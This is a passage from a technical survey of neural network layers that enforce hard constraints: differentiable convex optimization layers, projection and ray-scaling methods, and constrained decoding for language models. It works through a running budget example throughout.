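An OptNet user has to work out the matrices by hand, and the problem must be a QP. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, removed both restrictions by extending CVXPY, a language for stating optimization problems in Python. A user can write, for example,

minimize ‖Fx − g‖₂ + μ‖x‖₂
subject to x ≥ 0

where x is the variable and F, g and μ are parameters that the rest of the network supplies.

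The software must verify that the problem is convex before the parameters have values. CVXPY already had a grammar for this, disciplined convex programming, in which users build problems from functions of known curvature and combine them only in ways that preserve convexity. Agrawal and colleagues add rules about parameters and call the result disciplined parametrized programming. The new grammar treats a parameter as an affine expression (a linear one plus a constant), just like a variable. It accepts Fx, the product of a parameter and a variable, but rejects p₁p₂, the product of two parameters. A user can usually rewrite a rejected expression, in this case by adding a variable s with the constraint s = p₂ and writing p₁s.

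The additional rules let the software put every accepted problem into what Agrawal and colleagues call affine-solver-affine form, which has three stages:

1. An affine map turns the parameters into the data of a cone program.
2. A solver solves the cone program.
3. Another affine map recovers the solution of the original problem.

A cone program minimizes a linear function cᵀx while keeping b − Ax inside a convex cone, a convex set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points. To translate the example, the software replaces ‖Fx − g‖₂ with a new variable t and adds the condition ‖Fx − g‖₂ ≤ t, which requires the vector (Fx − g, t) to lie in such a cone. F and g then appear in A and b, unchanged except for their signs.

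Because the first map is affine, the software can store it as a sparse matrix and reuse it for new parameter values. The backward pass multiplies by the transpose, so gradients don't have to pass through the translation program. Using the stored matrix cut the translation time for a logistic regression problem from 18.9 to 1.5 milliseconds. Agrawal and colleagues handle the solver stage by differentiating the optimality conditions of the cone program, as OptNet does for QPs. If the resulting system is singular, they use a least-squares solution, which they describe as a heuristic. The layer was about as fast as OptNet's solver on dense QPs with 128 variables and about five times faster on sparse QPs with 1,024.

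### Differentiating the answer or the steps

OptNet and the CVXPY layers use implicit differentiation, which differentiates the equations that the solution satisfies, regardless of how the solver reached it. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) names unrolling as the other main approach. Unrolling treats each solver step as part of the network and backpropagates through all of them.

A simple solver for the budget example shows the difference. It starts from λ = 0 and repeats two steps:

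y ← r − λ · (1, 1)
λ ← λ + 0.25 · (y₁ + y₂ − h)

This is the multiplier update of Lagrangian training, but it runs inside the layer for a single input. With h = 1, the first three updates set λ to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and further updates bring it closer to 0.2. If the solver stops after three updates, the plan spends 1.05. Backpropagation through those updates gives a shift of 0.4375 per item for each unit of extra budget. Implicit differentiation uses the fact that λ no longer changes at the solution, and gives 0.5.

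The unrolled gradient is the correct derivative of the three-step plan that the layer outputs, and the implicit gradient is the correct derivative of the exact solution. *Differentiate the Solver, Not the Equation* (2026) measures the same discrepancy in a physical simulation. After one solver step, the implicit gradient was wrong by 37% for the state that the solver had computed, but by 20 steps the two gradients agreed. Implicit differentiation is therefore a good approximation only if the solver gets close to the solution.

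Unrolling has to store every intermediate step, and *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) analyses an early phase in which its derivatives are inaccurate. In one experiment in *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (2021), unrolling took 8 hours 5 minutes, while implicit differentiation took 1 hour 55 minutes for the same number of training iterations. In another experiment in that paper, on the positions of packed particles, the unrolled gradients failed to converge for many starting points. Unrolling is still useful for learning the solver's own settings, as in the fixed-length layer of *Residual-Controlled Douglas–Rachford Splitting for Differentiable Solver Layers* (2026).

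Implicit differentiation needs only the solution and its multipliers, so the forward and backward passes can use different methods. *A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (Linghu, Liu and Deng, 2026) solves the constrained problem with any QP solver, then differentiates a smoothed linear penalty instead of the KKT conditions. The solver has already computed the multipliers, so it is easy to choose a penalty weight above the largest one. The backward system then contains only the variables y. In the budget example, a weight of 0.4 and a smoothing parameter of 0.001 give a shift of 0.4975 per item, which approaches 0.5 as the smoothing shrinks. The penalty affects only the gradient, so the output still obeys the constraint.

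*dOPT* (Yang, Magoon and colleagues, 2026) also allows any solver and extends the approach to cone programs. For linear constraints, it is enough to keep only those that hold with equality at the solution. A curved boundary changes direction as the solution moves along it, so *dOPT* adds a term for its curvature.

### Splitting the problem into easy parts

For larger problems, the main obstacle is the forward pass, whose computation grows cubically with problem size. Butler and Kwon replace the interior-point method with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) for QPs whose inequalities are upper and lower bounds on each variable. ADMM keeps two copies of the output, x and z. In each round, it solves a linear system to find an x that meets the equalities, and clips each entry to its allowed range to find a z that meets the bounds. It then adds the difference between the copies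 to a running total, which pulls them together in later rounds.

The matrix of the linear system stays the same from round to round, so one factorization serves the whole solve. If Q and A are fixed, it serves the whole training run. The drawback is that ADMM never factorizes the KKT matrix, so OptNet's free backward pass is not available. Butler and Kwon instead write one round of ADMM as a function F and differentiate the equation v = F(v, θ), which holds once the rounds stop changing anything. Here v is the state of the solver and θ the layer's data. The derivative is

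dv/dθ = (I − ∂F/∂v)⁻¹ · ∂F/∂θ

This system is about a third of the size of the KKT system. On batches of 128 problems with 1,000 variables, the ADMM layer took less than 10 seconds for both passes, while OptNet took 150 seconds. Their times differed little below 100 variables. However, the comparison ran on a single processor thread, and Amos and Kolter designed OptNet's solver for a GPU.

Πnet applies a closely related method, the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, only to projections. Grontas and colleagues introduce an auxiliary variable a for the quantities that the inequalities limit. The feasible set then becomes the overlap of two sets that are each easy to project onto. The set 𝒜 contains the pairs (y, a) that satisfy all the equalities, including the one that defines a. The set 𝒦 is a box that keeps a within its limits. In the budget example, a = y₁ + y₂ and the box requires a ≤ 1.

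The algorithm keeps a running point s, with a part s_y for the output and a part s_a for the auxiliary variable. Each step makes three updates:

z ← projection of s onto 𝒜
t_y ← (2z_y − s_y + 2σr) / (1 + 2σ) and t_a ← 2z_a − s_a, clipped to the box
s ← s + ω · (t − z)

The settings σ and ω affect the speed of convergence, and the raw output r pulls the result towards the nearest feasible point. After the last step, the layer outputs z_y. With σ = 0.5, ω = 1 and s starting at (0.9, 0.5, 1.4), the budget example gives:

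| Step | First item | Second item | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 1.400 |
| 2 | 0.767 | 0.367 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 0.722 | 0.322 | 1.044 |
| 4 | 0.707 | 0.307 | 1.015 |

The excess falls to a third at every step, and the plan approaches (0.7, 0.3).

For the backward pass, Grontas and colleagues differentiate the fixed-point equation s = Φ(s, r), where Φ stands for one full step. Given the incoming gradient v with respect to s, they solve

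(I − ∂Φ/∂s)ᵀ ξ = v

and multiply ξᵀ by ∂Φ/∂r to get the gradient for the raw output. They never build this matrix. An iterative method, limited to 25 steps by default, needs only products with it, and each of its steps costs about as much as one forward step. Since the exact fixed point is out of reach, they use the last s from the forward pass. In their checks against numerical derivatives, the error fell quickly as the number of backward steps grew.

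If the matrix that defines 𝒜 is the same for every input, each forward step takes about n² operations. If it changes with the input, the layer has to invert it again each time, which takes about n³ operations. Specializing to projections helped in Πnet's benchmarks, and *LMI-Net* (2026) applies the same scheme to linear matrix inequalities, a type of constraint common in control engineering.

### What "guaranteed feasible" means

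The layer that Grontas and colleagues describe gives a feasible output for every input, whatever the network's weights, if the feasible set for that input is not empty and the solver converges. They say the output always lies in the feasible set, which is true of the exact projection but not of the layer as it runs unless both conditions hold.

The feasible set can be empty if rules conflict, for example if each of the two items must receive at least 0.6 from a budget of 1. Linghu and colleagues assume that the problem is feasible for all parameters of interest, and Grontas and colleagues assume a non-empty set for every input. For curved constraints, the convergence proof for Πnet also requires a point that satisfies them with strict inequality. Some solvers for cone programs can detect when rules conflict and return a certificate, a proof that no feasible point exists, which a system could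 use to refuse to act.

In practice, a solver stops before it fully converges. After any finite number of steps, Πnet's output z lies in 𝒜, so it meets the equalities exactly, up to rounding, but the inequalities only approximately. Because the budget rule is an inequality, even the fourth plan in the table exceeds the budget by 0.015. If the rule were that spending must equal 1, every row would add up to 1. In the ADMM layer, x meets the equalities and z meets the bounds after every round, but neither copy has to meet both until the two are equal.

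The remaining error matters less the faster it shrinks. With linear constraints, Πnet's error falls by a roughly constant factor per step, and the budget example needs 11 steps to bring the excess below 0.00001. For general convex constraints, Grontas and colleagues cite a slower rate, with the error inversely proportional to the number of steps, so reducing it a thousandfold can take a thousand times as many steps. An engineer who can't accept any overspending can tighten the limit by more than the expected error. If the layer's budget is set to 0.98, the fourth plan spends 0.996.

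The guarantee also applies only to the constraints that the layer contains. If training can adjust the constraints, as it did with the equalities in the Sudoku experiment, the output satisfies whatever constraints the network has learned. A fund that must never spend more than 1 therefore has to keep that limit fixed during training.

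## What projection layers can represent and what they do to gradients

A layer that always returns a feasible output could still make a network worse by preventing it from representing some good feasible functions, or by blocking the gradients that training needs to find them. Proofs have largely ruled out the first problem for linear and convex constraints. Blocked gradients remain a problem, and every known way of avoiding them has a drawback.

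### A closed-form layer for linear constraints

The layers in the previous section run a solver for every input. In HardNet, Min and Azizan replace the solver with a formula for constraints of the form

bˡ ≤ Ay ≤ bᵘ

The matrix A and both limits may depend on the input. Equal limits give an equality, and an infinite limit leaves one side open. For a raw output r, the layer returns

P(r) = r + A⁺ · [max(0, bˡ − Ar) − max(0, Ar − bᵘ)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

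The bracket lists how far r violates each constraint. Since A · A⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying the bracket by A⁺ gives the output change that corrects exactly those violations. Every quantity outside its limits moves to the nearest limit, and every other quantity keeps its value. In the budget example, A = (1, 1), A⁺ = (½, ½) and the violation is 0.4, so the layer cuts each item by 0.2 and returns (0.7, 0.3).

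This is the nearest feasible point when there is one constraint, but often not when there are several. Suppose the first item must also lie between 0 and 1. The raw plan (0.9, 0.5) already meets that rule, so the layer keeps the first item at 0.9 and takes the whole cut from the second, which gives (0.9, 0.1). The nearest feasible plan is still (0.7, 0.3).

The formula requires AAᵀ to be invertible, so the rows of A must be linearly independent and can't outnumber the outputs. This excludes some ordinary problems, such as the budget example when neither item may be negative, because A then has three rows for only two outputs.

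### Why the layer loses no functions

Large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs to any desired accuracy, a property called universal approximation. Min and Azizan prove that HardNet keeps this property for all continuous functions that satisfy the constraints, provided that A varies continuously with the input.

The proof compares the layer's output with a feasible target t. Because t obeys every constraint, r can violate a constraint only by as much as r and t differ in the quantity that it limits. The violations therefore have a total length of at most ‖A‖ · ‖r − t‖, and multiplying by A⁺ stretches them by at most ‖A⁺‖. Counting lower and upper limits separately gives

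‖P(r) − t‖ ≤ (1 + 2 · ‖A⁺‖ · ‖A‖) · ‖r − t‖

On a closed and bounded set of inputs, the factor in brackets stays below some constant K. Adding the layer to an ordinary network that gets within ε/K of the target therefore produces a network that gets within ε.

For a layer that returns the nearest point of a convex set, the factor is 1, which means projection never moves an output further from a feasible target. This is because the raw output, its projection and the target form a triangle whose angle at the projection is at least 90 degrees, so the side from the raw output to the target is the longest.

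HardNet's factor can be much larger when two constraints point in nearly the same direction. Suppose the second constraint is y₁ + 1.1y₂ ≤ 1.5. The raw plan meets it with a value of 1.45, so the layer must keep that value while lowering total spending to 1. The only plan that does both is (−3.5, 4.5), which is feasible but absurd, and the factor is about 85. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and a network feeding such a layer would have to be very accurate for the layer's output to be any good.

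Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove the limit on the number of constraints. Their layer applies to constraints Ay ≤ b and leaves r alone if it is feasible. Otherwise, it goes through the subsets S of constraints that are no larger than the number of outputs, and computes a candidate for each:

y_S = r − A_S⁺(A_S r − b_S) + (I − A_S⁺A_S) · u

The first two terms move r to the nearest point where the constraints in S hold with equality. The last term uses the vector u, which comes from a second trained network, to move the candidate along those constraints. The layer then discards the infeasible candidates and returns the remaining one nearest to r. At least one candidate remains if the feasible set isn't empty, because some subset of the constraints holds with equality only at feasible points, such as a corner of the feasible set.

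With non-negative spending, the budget example has six candidates, one for each of the three single constraints and one for each of the three pairs. If u is zero, the layer is an ordinary projection and returns the nearest candidate, (0.7, 0.3). If u = (0.1, −0.1), it returns (0.8, 0.2), so the network can learn which point on the budget line to return. Zhao and colleagues prove that the full construction also keeps universal approximation.

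The number of subsets can reach 2ᵐ − 1 for m constraints. On test problems with only five outputs, the layer took about 1.3 seconds for 1,000 inputs. HardNet took 0.002 seconds but violated nearly all the equality constraints. A "Lite" version of the layer that tries only single constraints and the largest subsets took 0.7 seconds. The layer's output can also change abruptly. With u = (0.1, −0.1), the layer leaves (0.5, 0.5) unchanged but returns roughly (0.6, 0.4) if both amounts rise very slightly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their layer may produce discontinuous commands when it controls a robot.

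### How a projection loses gradients

For any raw plan that exceeds the budget, the projection is

P(r) = r − ½(r₁ + r₂ − 1) · (1, 1)

Its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to r, is

J = I − ½ · 11ᵀ, with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½)

Here 1 is the column vector of ones. The matrix has rank one because, as the previous section showed, equal changes to both raw amounts leave the plan unchanged. Backpropagation multiplies the incoming gradient by this matrix, which removes the gradient's component along (1, 1).

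This does no harm if the best plan spends the whole budget. Suppose instead that the best plan is t = (0.3, 0.2), which spends only half of it, and that the loss is ½‖P(r) − t‖². When the output is (0.7, 0.3), the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is (0.4, 0.1), and the layer passes back only (0.15, −0.15). If gradient descent adjusts r directly, it moves money from the first item to the second until the output is (0.55, 0.45). The incoming gradient is then (0.25, 0.25), which J maps to zero, so training stops at a plan that spends twice as much as the best one.

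HardNet's layer has the same weakness. Min and Azizan show that no gradient reaches the network when the loss gradient at the layer's output is a linear combination of the rows of A whose constraints the raw output r violates. If there are as many constraints as outputs and r violates all of them, the layer's Jacobian is zero and the network learns nothing from that input.

They argue that this is rare in practice because a network shares its weights across inputs, so a gradient from one example can also move the raw output for another. They trained a small network on one example, and it got stuck at a learning rate of 0.01. It reached the target when they either added a second example or raised the rate to 0.1. This shows that a network can escape, but a test of one small network on two examples is weak evidence about how often larger networks do.

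An extra soft term in the loss can also supply the missing direction, which makes the built-in constraint easier to train. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025), in *ENFORCE*, penalize the squared distance between the raw output and its projection. At r = (0.9, 0.5), this penalty has the gradient (0.4, 0.4), which is the direction that the projection removes. The gradient shrinks to zero at the budget line, so the penalty alone moves the raw plan to the line but not inside the feasible set. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, also compare the raw output directly with the target, which would pull the raw plan inside the set, but this works only if the training data include targets. Min and Azizan suggest training with a penalty for a while before switching on the layer.

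### Scaling along a ray

A different kind of layer picks a point a strictly inside the feasible set, called the anchor, and pulls an infeasible output straight towards it until it reaches the boundary. RAYEN, a 2023 method by Tordesillas, How and Hutter, works this way. For linear constraints Gy ≤ h, the result is

q(r) = a + α · (r − a)

where α is the smallest value of (hᵢ − Gᵢa) / Gᵢ(r − a) among the constraints that the ray approaches, or 1 if r is already feasible. This needs no solver, and the work is proportional to the number of constraints times the number of outputs. RAYEN also handles quadratic constraints and some other convex types. With the anchor (0, 0), the raw plan (0.9, 0.5) shrinks by a factor of 1/1.4 to (0.64, 0.36).

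RAYEN applies only to feasible sets that don't change with the input, since each new set would need its own anchor. It also loses gradients, but in a different direction, along the ray. All infeasible points on the same ray have the same output, so the gradient carries no information about how far outside the set a point is.

Schneider and Kuhn designed Soft-Radial Projection to keep that signal. It takes the result of the ray scaling and pulls it further in:

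p(r) = a + φ(‖r − a‖²) · (q(r) − a)

The factor φ starts above 0 at the anchor and rises towards 1 with distance, without ever reaching it. One of their choices is φ(d) = ε + (1 − ε) · d/(d + λ). With ε = 0.1, λ = 1 and the anchor (0, 0), total spending in the budget example is:

| Raw plan | Raw | Ray scaling | Soft-Radial Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
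| (1.8, 1.0) | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| (9, 5) | 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Schneider and Kuhn prove that the map is now a homeomorphism from the whole output space onto the interior of the feasible set, which means that it is continuous, has a continuous inverse, and always gives different raw plans different outputs. Its Jacobian is invertible wherever it exists, so a non-zero gradient never becomes exactly zero, and training would not stop at (0.55, 0.45) in the example above. To prove universal approximation, one moves the target function slightly into the interior, uses the inverse to find the raw outputs that would produce it, and approximates those with an ordinary network.

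The layer gives up several things in return:

- **The boundary.** A network can approach a plan that spends exactly 1 only by making its raw output ever larger. Schneider and Kuhn bound the resulting loss of quality, which shrinks as φ approaches 1.
- **Strong gradients far out.** Along the ray in the table, the gradient is about 270 times smaller at (9, 5) than at (0.9, 0.5). A smaller λ brings outputs closer to the boundary but weakens the gradient sooner. With λ = 0.01, the raw plan (0.9, 0.5) already leads to spending of 0.99, but the gradient there is 27 times weaker than with λ = 1.
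- **Use after training.** The layer changes feasible plans too, as the first row shows, so an engineer can't simply attach it to a finished network.
- **Freedom from an anchor.** If the feasible set changes with the input, each input may need a new anchor, and one close to the boundary makes training less stable.

Schneider and Kuhn compared the layers in two experiments, each with five random seeds. In one, a network assigned vehicles to 150 city zones, with a limit for each zone. The ordinary projection met 72% of demand, while Soft-Radial Projection, RAYEN and adapted versions of HardNet and DC3 (described below) all met 84%. The ordinary projection's weak result fits the theory of gradient loss. But RAYEN also sends many raw outputs to the same point, and it did as well as Soft-Radial Projection, which doesn't. Losing a gradient direction is therefore not always harmful, and which direction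 a layer loses may matter.

The new layer did better in the other experiment, where a network divided money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each, to maximize the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. Soft-Radial Projection reached 0.70, RAYEN 0.60 and the ordinary projection 0.44. Better gradients may explain only part of this advantage. The layer also pulls every portfolio towards a fixed anchor, which probably makes the portfolio steadier. Its turnover was 0.04, against 0.11 for RAYEN, and lower turnover reduces trading costs, which were included in the Sharpe ratio.

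Schneider and Kuhn cite an earlier use of a homeomorphism for this purpose, the 2024 homeomorphic projection method by Liang, Chen and Low. A homeomorphism from the whole output space cannot create holes or separate pieces, so it can't cover a feasible set that surrounds an obstacle.

### Completing, correcting and approaching from inside

In DC3 (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021), the network predicts only some of the outputs, and a completion step solves the equality constraints for the rest. DC3 then reduces any inequality violations by gradient descent, moving only in directions that keep the equalities satisfied.

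Suppose spending must equal 1 and the first item may not exceed 0.6. If the network predicts 0.9 for the first item, completion sets the second to 0.1, which leaves the first item 0.3 over its limit. With gradient descent on the squared excess and a step size of 0.1, each step leaves 80% of the excess, so after ten steps the first item is still 0.03 too high. For linear constraints the excess approaches zero as the steps continue, but Min and Azizan note that DC3 has no general guarantee and is sensitive to the number and size of the steps.

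Completion can also fail if the constraints depend on the input. Min and Azizan give the example x · y₁ + (x − 1) · y₂ = 1. At x = 0, y₁ drops out of the equation, so the equation can't determine it. At x = 1, the same happens to y₂. Completion therefore can't solve for the same output at every input.

Most iterative layers approach the feasible set from outside, so stopping early leaves a violation. Findeisen and colleagues start from inside. Their feasible set is an ellipsoid with centre v:

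g(y) = (y − v)ᵀM(y − v) ≤ 1

The layer starts at v and takes a fixed number of gradient steps on

½‖y − r‖² + (m/k) · g(y)ᵏ

The first term pulls y towards the raw output r. The second is small near the centre and grows towards the boundary, more steeply at each step because the exponent k increases. Findeisen and colleagues give a lower limit for m and an upper limit for the step size, and prove that every step stays inside the ellipsoid when both limits are met. An engineer can therefore stop after any number of steps, and the only drawback of stopping early is that y may be farther from the feasible point nearest to r.

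They also bound that distance. The bound shrinks slowly if the raw output is far outside the ellipsoid or the ellipsoid is long and thin. When the ellipsoid is a ball and r lies three times as far from the centre as the boundary, the bound on the squared distance falls only as 1/√N, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. The actual error can be far smaller than the bound. In this case, y reaches exactly the right point in one step with the smallest allowed m and the largest allowed step size. Since the layer approximates a projection, its gradient can still vanish, which is why Findeisen and colleagues added the direct comparison with the target.

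### Feasible sets that are not convex

The results so far depend largely on the feasible set being convex. Suppose the output must lie on the circle y₁² + y₂² = 1, the true answer is (−1, 0) and the network outputs (0.1, 0). The projection moves the output to the nearest feasible point, (1, 0), and increases the error from 1.1 to 2, which could never happen with a convex set. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann point out that projecting onto a curved set can therefore hinder training, so they switch their layer on only when it lowers the loss.

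Their method, ENFORCE, handles equalities c(y) = 0 that are smooth but may be curved. It replaces the curve with its tangent at the current point, projects onto the tangent and repeats:

y ← y − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹ · c(y)

Here B is the Jacobian of c at y. From (2, 0), the first coordinate goes to 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003, so three steps almost reach the circle. From (0.1, 0), the first step jumps to 5.05, and at the centre the formula divides by zero. The method therefore needs a network that is already reasonably accurate. The layer stops at a chosen tolerance, although Lastrucci and Schweidtmann call the result exact. They do not prove convergence, but suggest that the theory of a related optimization method might help. In a test with one input and two outputs, an ordinary network violated the constraint by up to 17% of the largest value in the data, and ENFORCE by less than 0.0001%. The computation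 per step grows with the cube of the number of constraints, which Lastrucci and Schweidtmann consider a burden above about 1,000 constraints.

Goertzen, Alim, Min and Azizan (2026), in *HardNet++*, extend the approach to inequalities and add a damping term ε:

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ · v(y)

J is the Jacobian of all the constraints, and v(y) is the vector of violations. Without damping, each step has to move parallel to the boundaries of the constraints that already hold, as in HardNet. When the boundaries are curved, this can keep the output from ever reaching the feasible set. Damping relaxes that restriction and also shortens overly long steps. From (0.1, 0) with ε = 0.3, the first coordinate moves to 0.68 and then 1.02, while the first undamped step would take it to 5.05.

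Goertzen and colleagues prove that V = ½‖v(y)‖² shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, so the violation tends to zero. They assume that the constraints and V are smooth enough, that the damping is large enough, and that the gradient of V is never small while a violation remains. The last assumption is the most demanding. It fails even for a single point that must stay outside a circle, because the violation is greatest at the centre but its gradient there is zero. In practice, the theorem covers only starting points from which the steps avoid such places.

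HardNet++ was tested on planning a vehicle's path around an obstacle, a problem with 50 variables and 80 constraints. After 500 steps, its average violation of the equations of motion was 0.001 and its largest was 0.058, against 0.21 for a network trained with penalties. DC3 met those equations exactly, but its largest violation of the limits on the vehicle's state was 0.066, against 0.006 for HardNet++. The objective to be minimized was on average 1.4% higher for HardNet++'s plans than for a conventional solver's, and 13.6% higher for DC3's.

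KKT-Hardnet, which Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, describe, applies Newton's method to the KKT conditions of the nearest-point problem. Each inequality gets a slack variable s, which measures the room to spare, and a multiplier μ. The single equation

μ + s − √(μ² + s²) = 0

holds exactly when neither is negative and at least one is zero, so the whole problem becomes a system of equations. Iftakher and colleagues write that this keeps μ and s non-negative during all iterations, but the equation ensures it only once the solver has satisfied it.

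If the constraints are not convex, a point that satisfies the KKT conditions may not be the feasible point nearest to the raw output. For the raw output (2, 0) and the unit circle, the conditions hold at both the nearest point, (1, 0), and the farthest, (−1, 0). Iftakher and colleagues accept this because guaranteeing the nearest point could take too much computation. An optional version of their method rewrites products and powers as exponentials, but it requires non-negative outputs.

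In the simplest test by Iftakher and colleagues, KKT-Hardnet's average constraint violation on new data was about 0.00000004, compared with 0.12 for a network trained with a penalty and 9.1 for an unconstrained one. KKT-Hardnet also had the lowest prediction error. The penalty network had the highest, but they report only one penalty weight for this test, 100, and another weight might have worked better.

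### The methods compared

The table includes Πnet, the projection solver from the previous section. "Always" assumes a non-empty feasible set and exact arithmetic.

| Method | Constraints | Can vary with the input | Feasibility | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Linear, with independent rows | Yes | Always | One formula |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear inequalities | Yes | Always | Up to 2ᵐ − 1 candidates |
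| Πnet | Convex | Yes | Inequalities only in the limit | Repeated projections |
| RAYEN | Linear, quadratic and some other convex types | No | Always | One formula |
| Soft-Radial Projection | Convex | Yes, but may need new anchors | Always, but never on the boundary | One formula, or a search along a line |
| DC3 | Linear and nonlinear | Yes | In the limit if linear, otherwise no guarantee | Completion and gradient steps |
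| Polynomial safety layer | One ellipsoid | Yes | Always, but nearest point only in the limit | Fixed number of steps |
| HardNet++ | Smooth, may be non-convex | Yes | In the limit, under strong assumptions | Repeated linear systems |
| ENFORCE | Smooth equalities | Yes | To a tolerance, if the steps converge | Repeated linear systems |
| KKT-Hardnet | Smooth, may be non-convex | Yes | To a tolerance, if Newton's method converges | Repeated, larger linear systems |

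## Constrained decoding and its effect on a model's answers

For each token it writes, a language model takes the prompt and the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The decoder then picks the next token, either at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or by taking the likeliest one (greedy decoding). Leaving out the prompt, the probability of a whole output w = w₁ … wₙ is the product of the steps:

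P(w) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Constrained decoding acts on the choice of each token instead of correcting the finished output, because projection layers don't carry over to text. The best guarantees for projection layers need a convex feasible set, where every point between two feasible points is also feasible. But there is no halfway point between two valid files in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Texts with similar spelling can also have very different meanings, since deleting one minus sign turns a debt into a credit.

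### Masking invalid tokens

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, set out the general algorithm, which repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token.
2. A checker tests, for each token, whether the text so far plus that token could still become a valid output.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every token that fails the test to zero. The list of passes and failures is the mask.
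4. The decoder divides the remaining probabilities by their sum Z, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.

For simple formats, the checker is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for which characters move it from one state to another. Formats with brackets nested to any depth need a grammar and a parser, which keeps track of the open brackets. Tokens complicate the check because they rarely match the units of the grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) points out that a token may contain only part of a keyword, and the parser's state doesn't change until the keyword is complete.

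Unlike a projection, constrained decoding can't change an amount the model has already written. In the budget example, suppose the model writes its plan as two amounts between 0.0 and 0.9, such as "0.7, 0.3". An automaton can enforce the budget of 1 by storing the first amount, which has only ten possible values. If the model would otherwise write "0.9, 0.5", the mask allows only 0 or 1 as the digit after "0.9, 0.", so the result is (0.9, 0.0) or (0.9, 0.1). Both are within the budget, but the whole cut falls on the second item, whereas a projection would reduce both amounts and give (0.7, 0.3).

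The mask guarantees that every completed output has the right form. If generation reaches its token limit first, the output is only the beginning of a valid text and may lack its closing brackets. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that 55.7% of outputs were valid when the prompt only asked for a format and 92.2% when a mask enforced it. Unfinished outputs would explain why the second figure is not 100%. The algorithm also needs at least one allowed token with a positive probability at every step, or it has nothing to pick.

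Constrained decoding can guarantee that an answer is well formed, but not that it is true or does what the user intended. A JSON file that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is valid, and a well-formed tool call can name the wrong tool. A mask can enforce only the restrictions that someone can write down. Maninger and colleagues did this for web services by translating each service's machine-readable specification into constraints on the code that calls it. This eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments, though the model could still choose a legal address other than the one the user needed. On their synthetic tasks, the share of correct calls rose by 209% on average when the model wrote the whole call, and by 143% when the address was already given.

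### How masking distorts the model's choices

The checker tests only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to produce one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. Without the constraint, the model would reach a valid ending with probability 0.01 after A and with probability 1 after B.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share of valid outputs | Share under masking |
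|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 8.3% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 91.7% | 10% |

Only 10.9% of the model's unconstrained outputs are valid, and most of those start with B. With masking, the output still starts with A 90% of the time, because the mask allows both tokens. After A, masking forces the text into an ending that is very unlikely under the model.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with Mixtral, an open model, in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They prompted it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. The model starts with 0 or 1 about equally often. Whenever it started with 0, the mask forced it to write 00000, which ends in the wrong digit. Under the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, although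 the grammar accepts eight strings that do.

Greedy decoding can have the same problem. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose most likely next words are "great" and "huge", neither of which the grammar allows. The decoder picks the most likely allowed word, "real", and produces "real disaster", even though "major success" was also available.

### Sampling valid outputs in the right proportions

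Park and colleagues call the undistorted task grammar-aligned decoding. The aim is to draw each valid output w with probability

Q(w) = P(w) / (total probability of all valid outputs)

and never to draw an invalid one. A decoder can do this token by token if it weights every token by the chance c that the model, continuing freely from there, would produce a valid output:

Q(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ∝ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) · c(w₁ … wᵢ)

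In the example, c is 0.01 after A and 1 after B, which gives the correct shares of 8.3% and 91.7%. Ordinary masking in effect replaces every c above zero with 1.

Computing c is difficult because it requires a sum over every possible continuation. The sum is feasible for simpler models, such as hidden Markov models, in which the next state depends only on the present one. *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (Patel and Damiano, 2026) computes it for these models, where all histories that lead to the same state of the model and of the constraint's automaton can share one calculation. But a language model's next token depends on the entire text so far, so no two histories can share a calculation.

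The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which generates complete outputs without a mask and discards the invalid ones. It needs about nine attempts on average in the example, but can need impractically many for long outputs and strict grammars. Park and colleagues propose a compromise called ASAp, which learns c from its own samples. It starts with ordinary masking. After each output, it lowers its estimates of c according to how much probability the mask removed along the way.

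The first output in the example probably begins with A. If the invalid 99% lies entirely in the token right after A, the decoder detects all of it in that one sample and lowers its estimate for A from 1 to 0.01, which reduces A's chance on the next draw to 8.3%. In real text, the invalid continuations are spread over many later branches, and the decoder needs a sample to find each branch. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and eventually converge to them.

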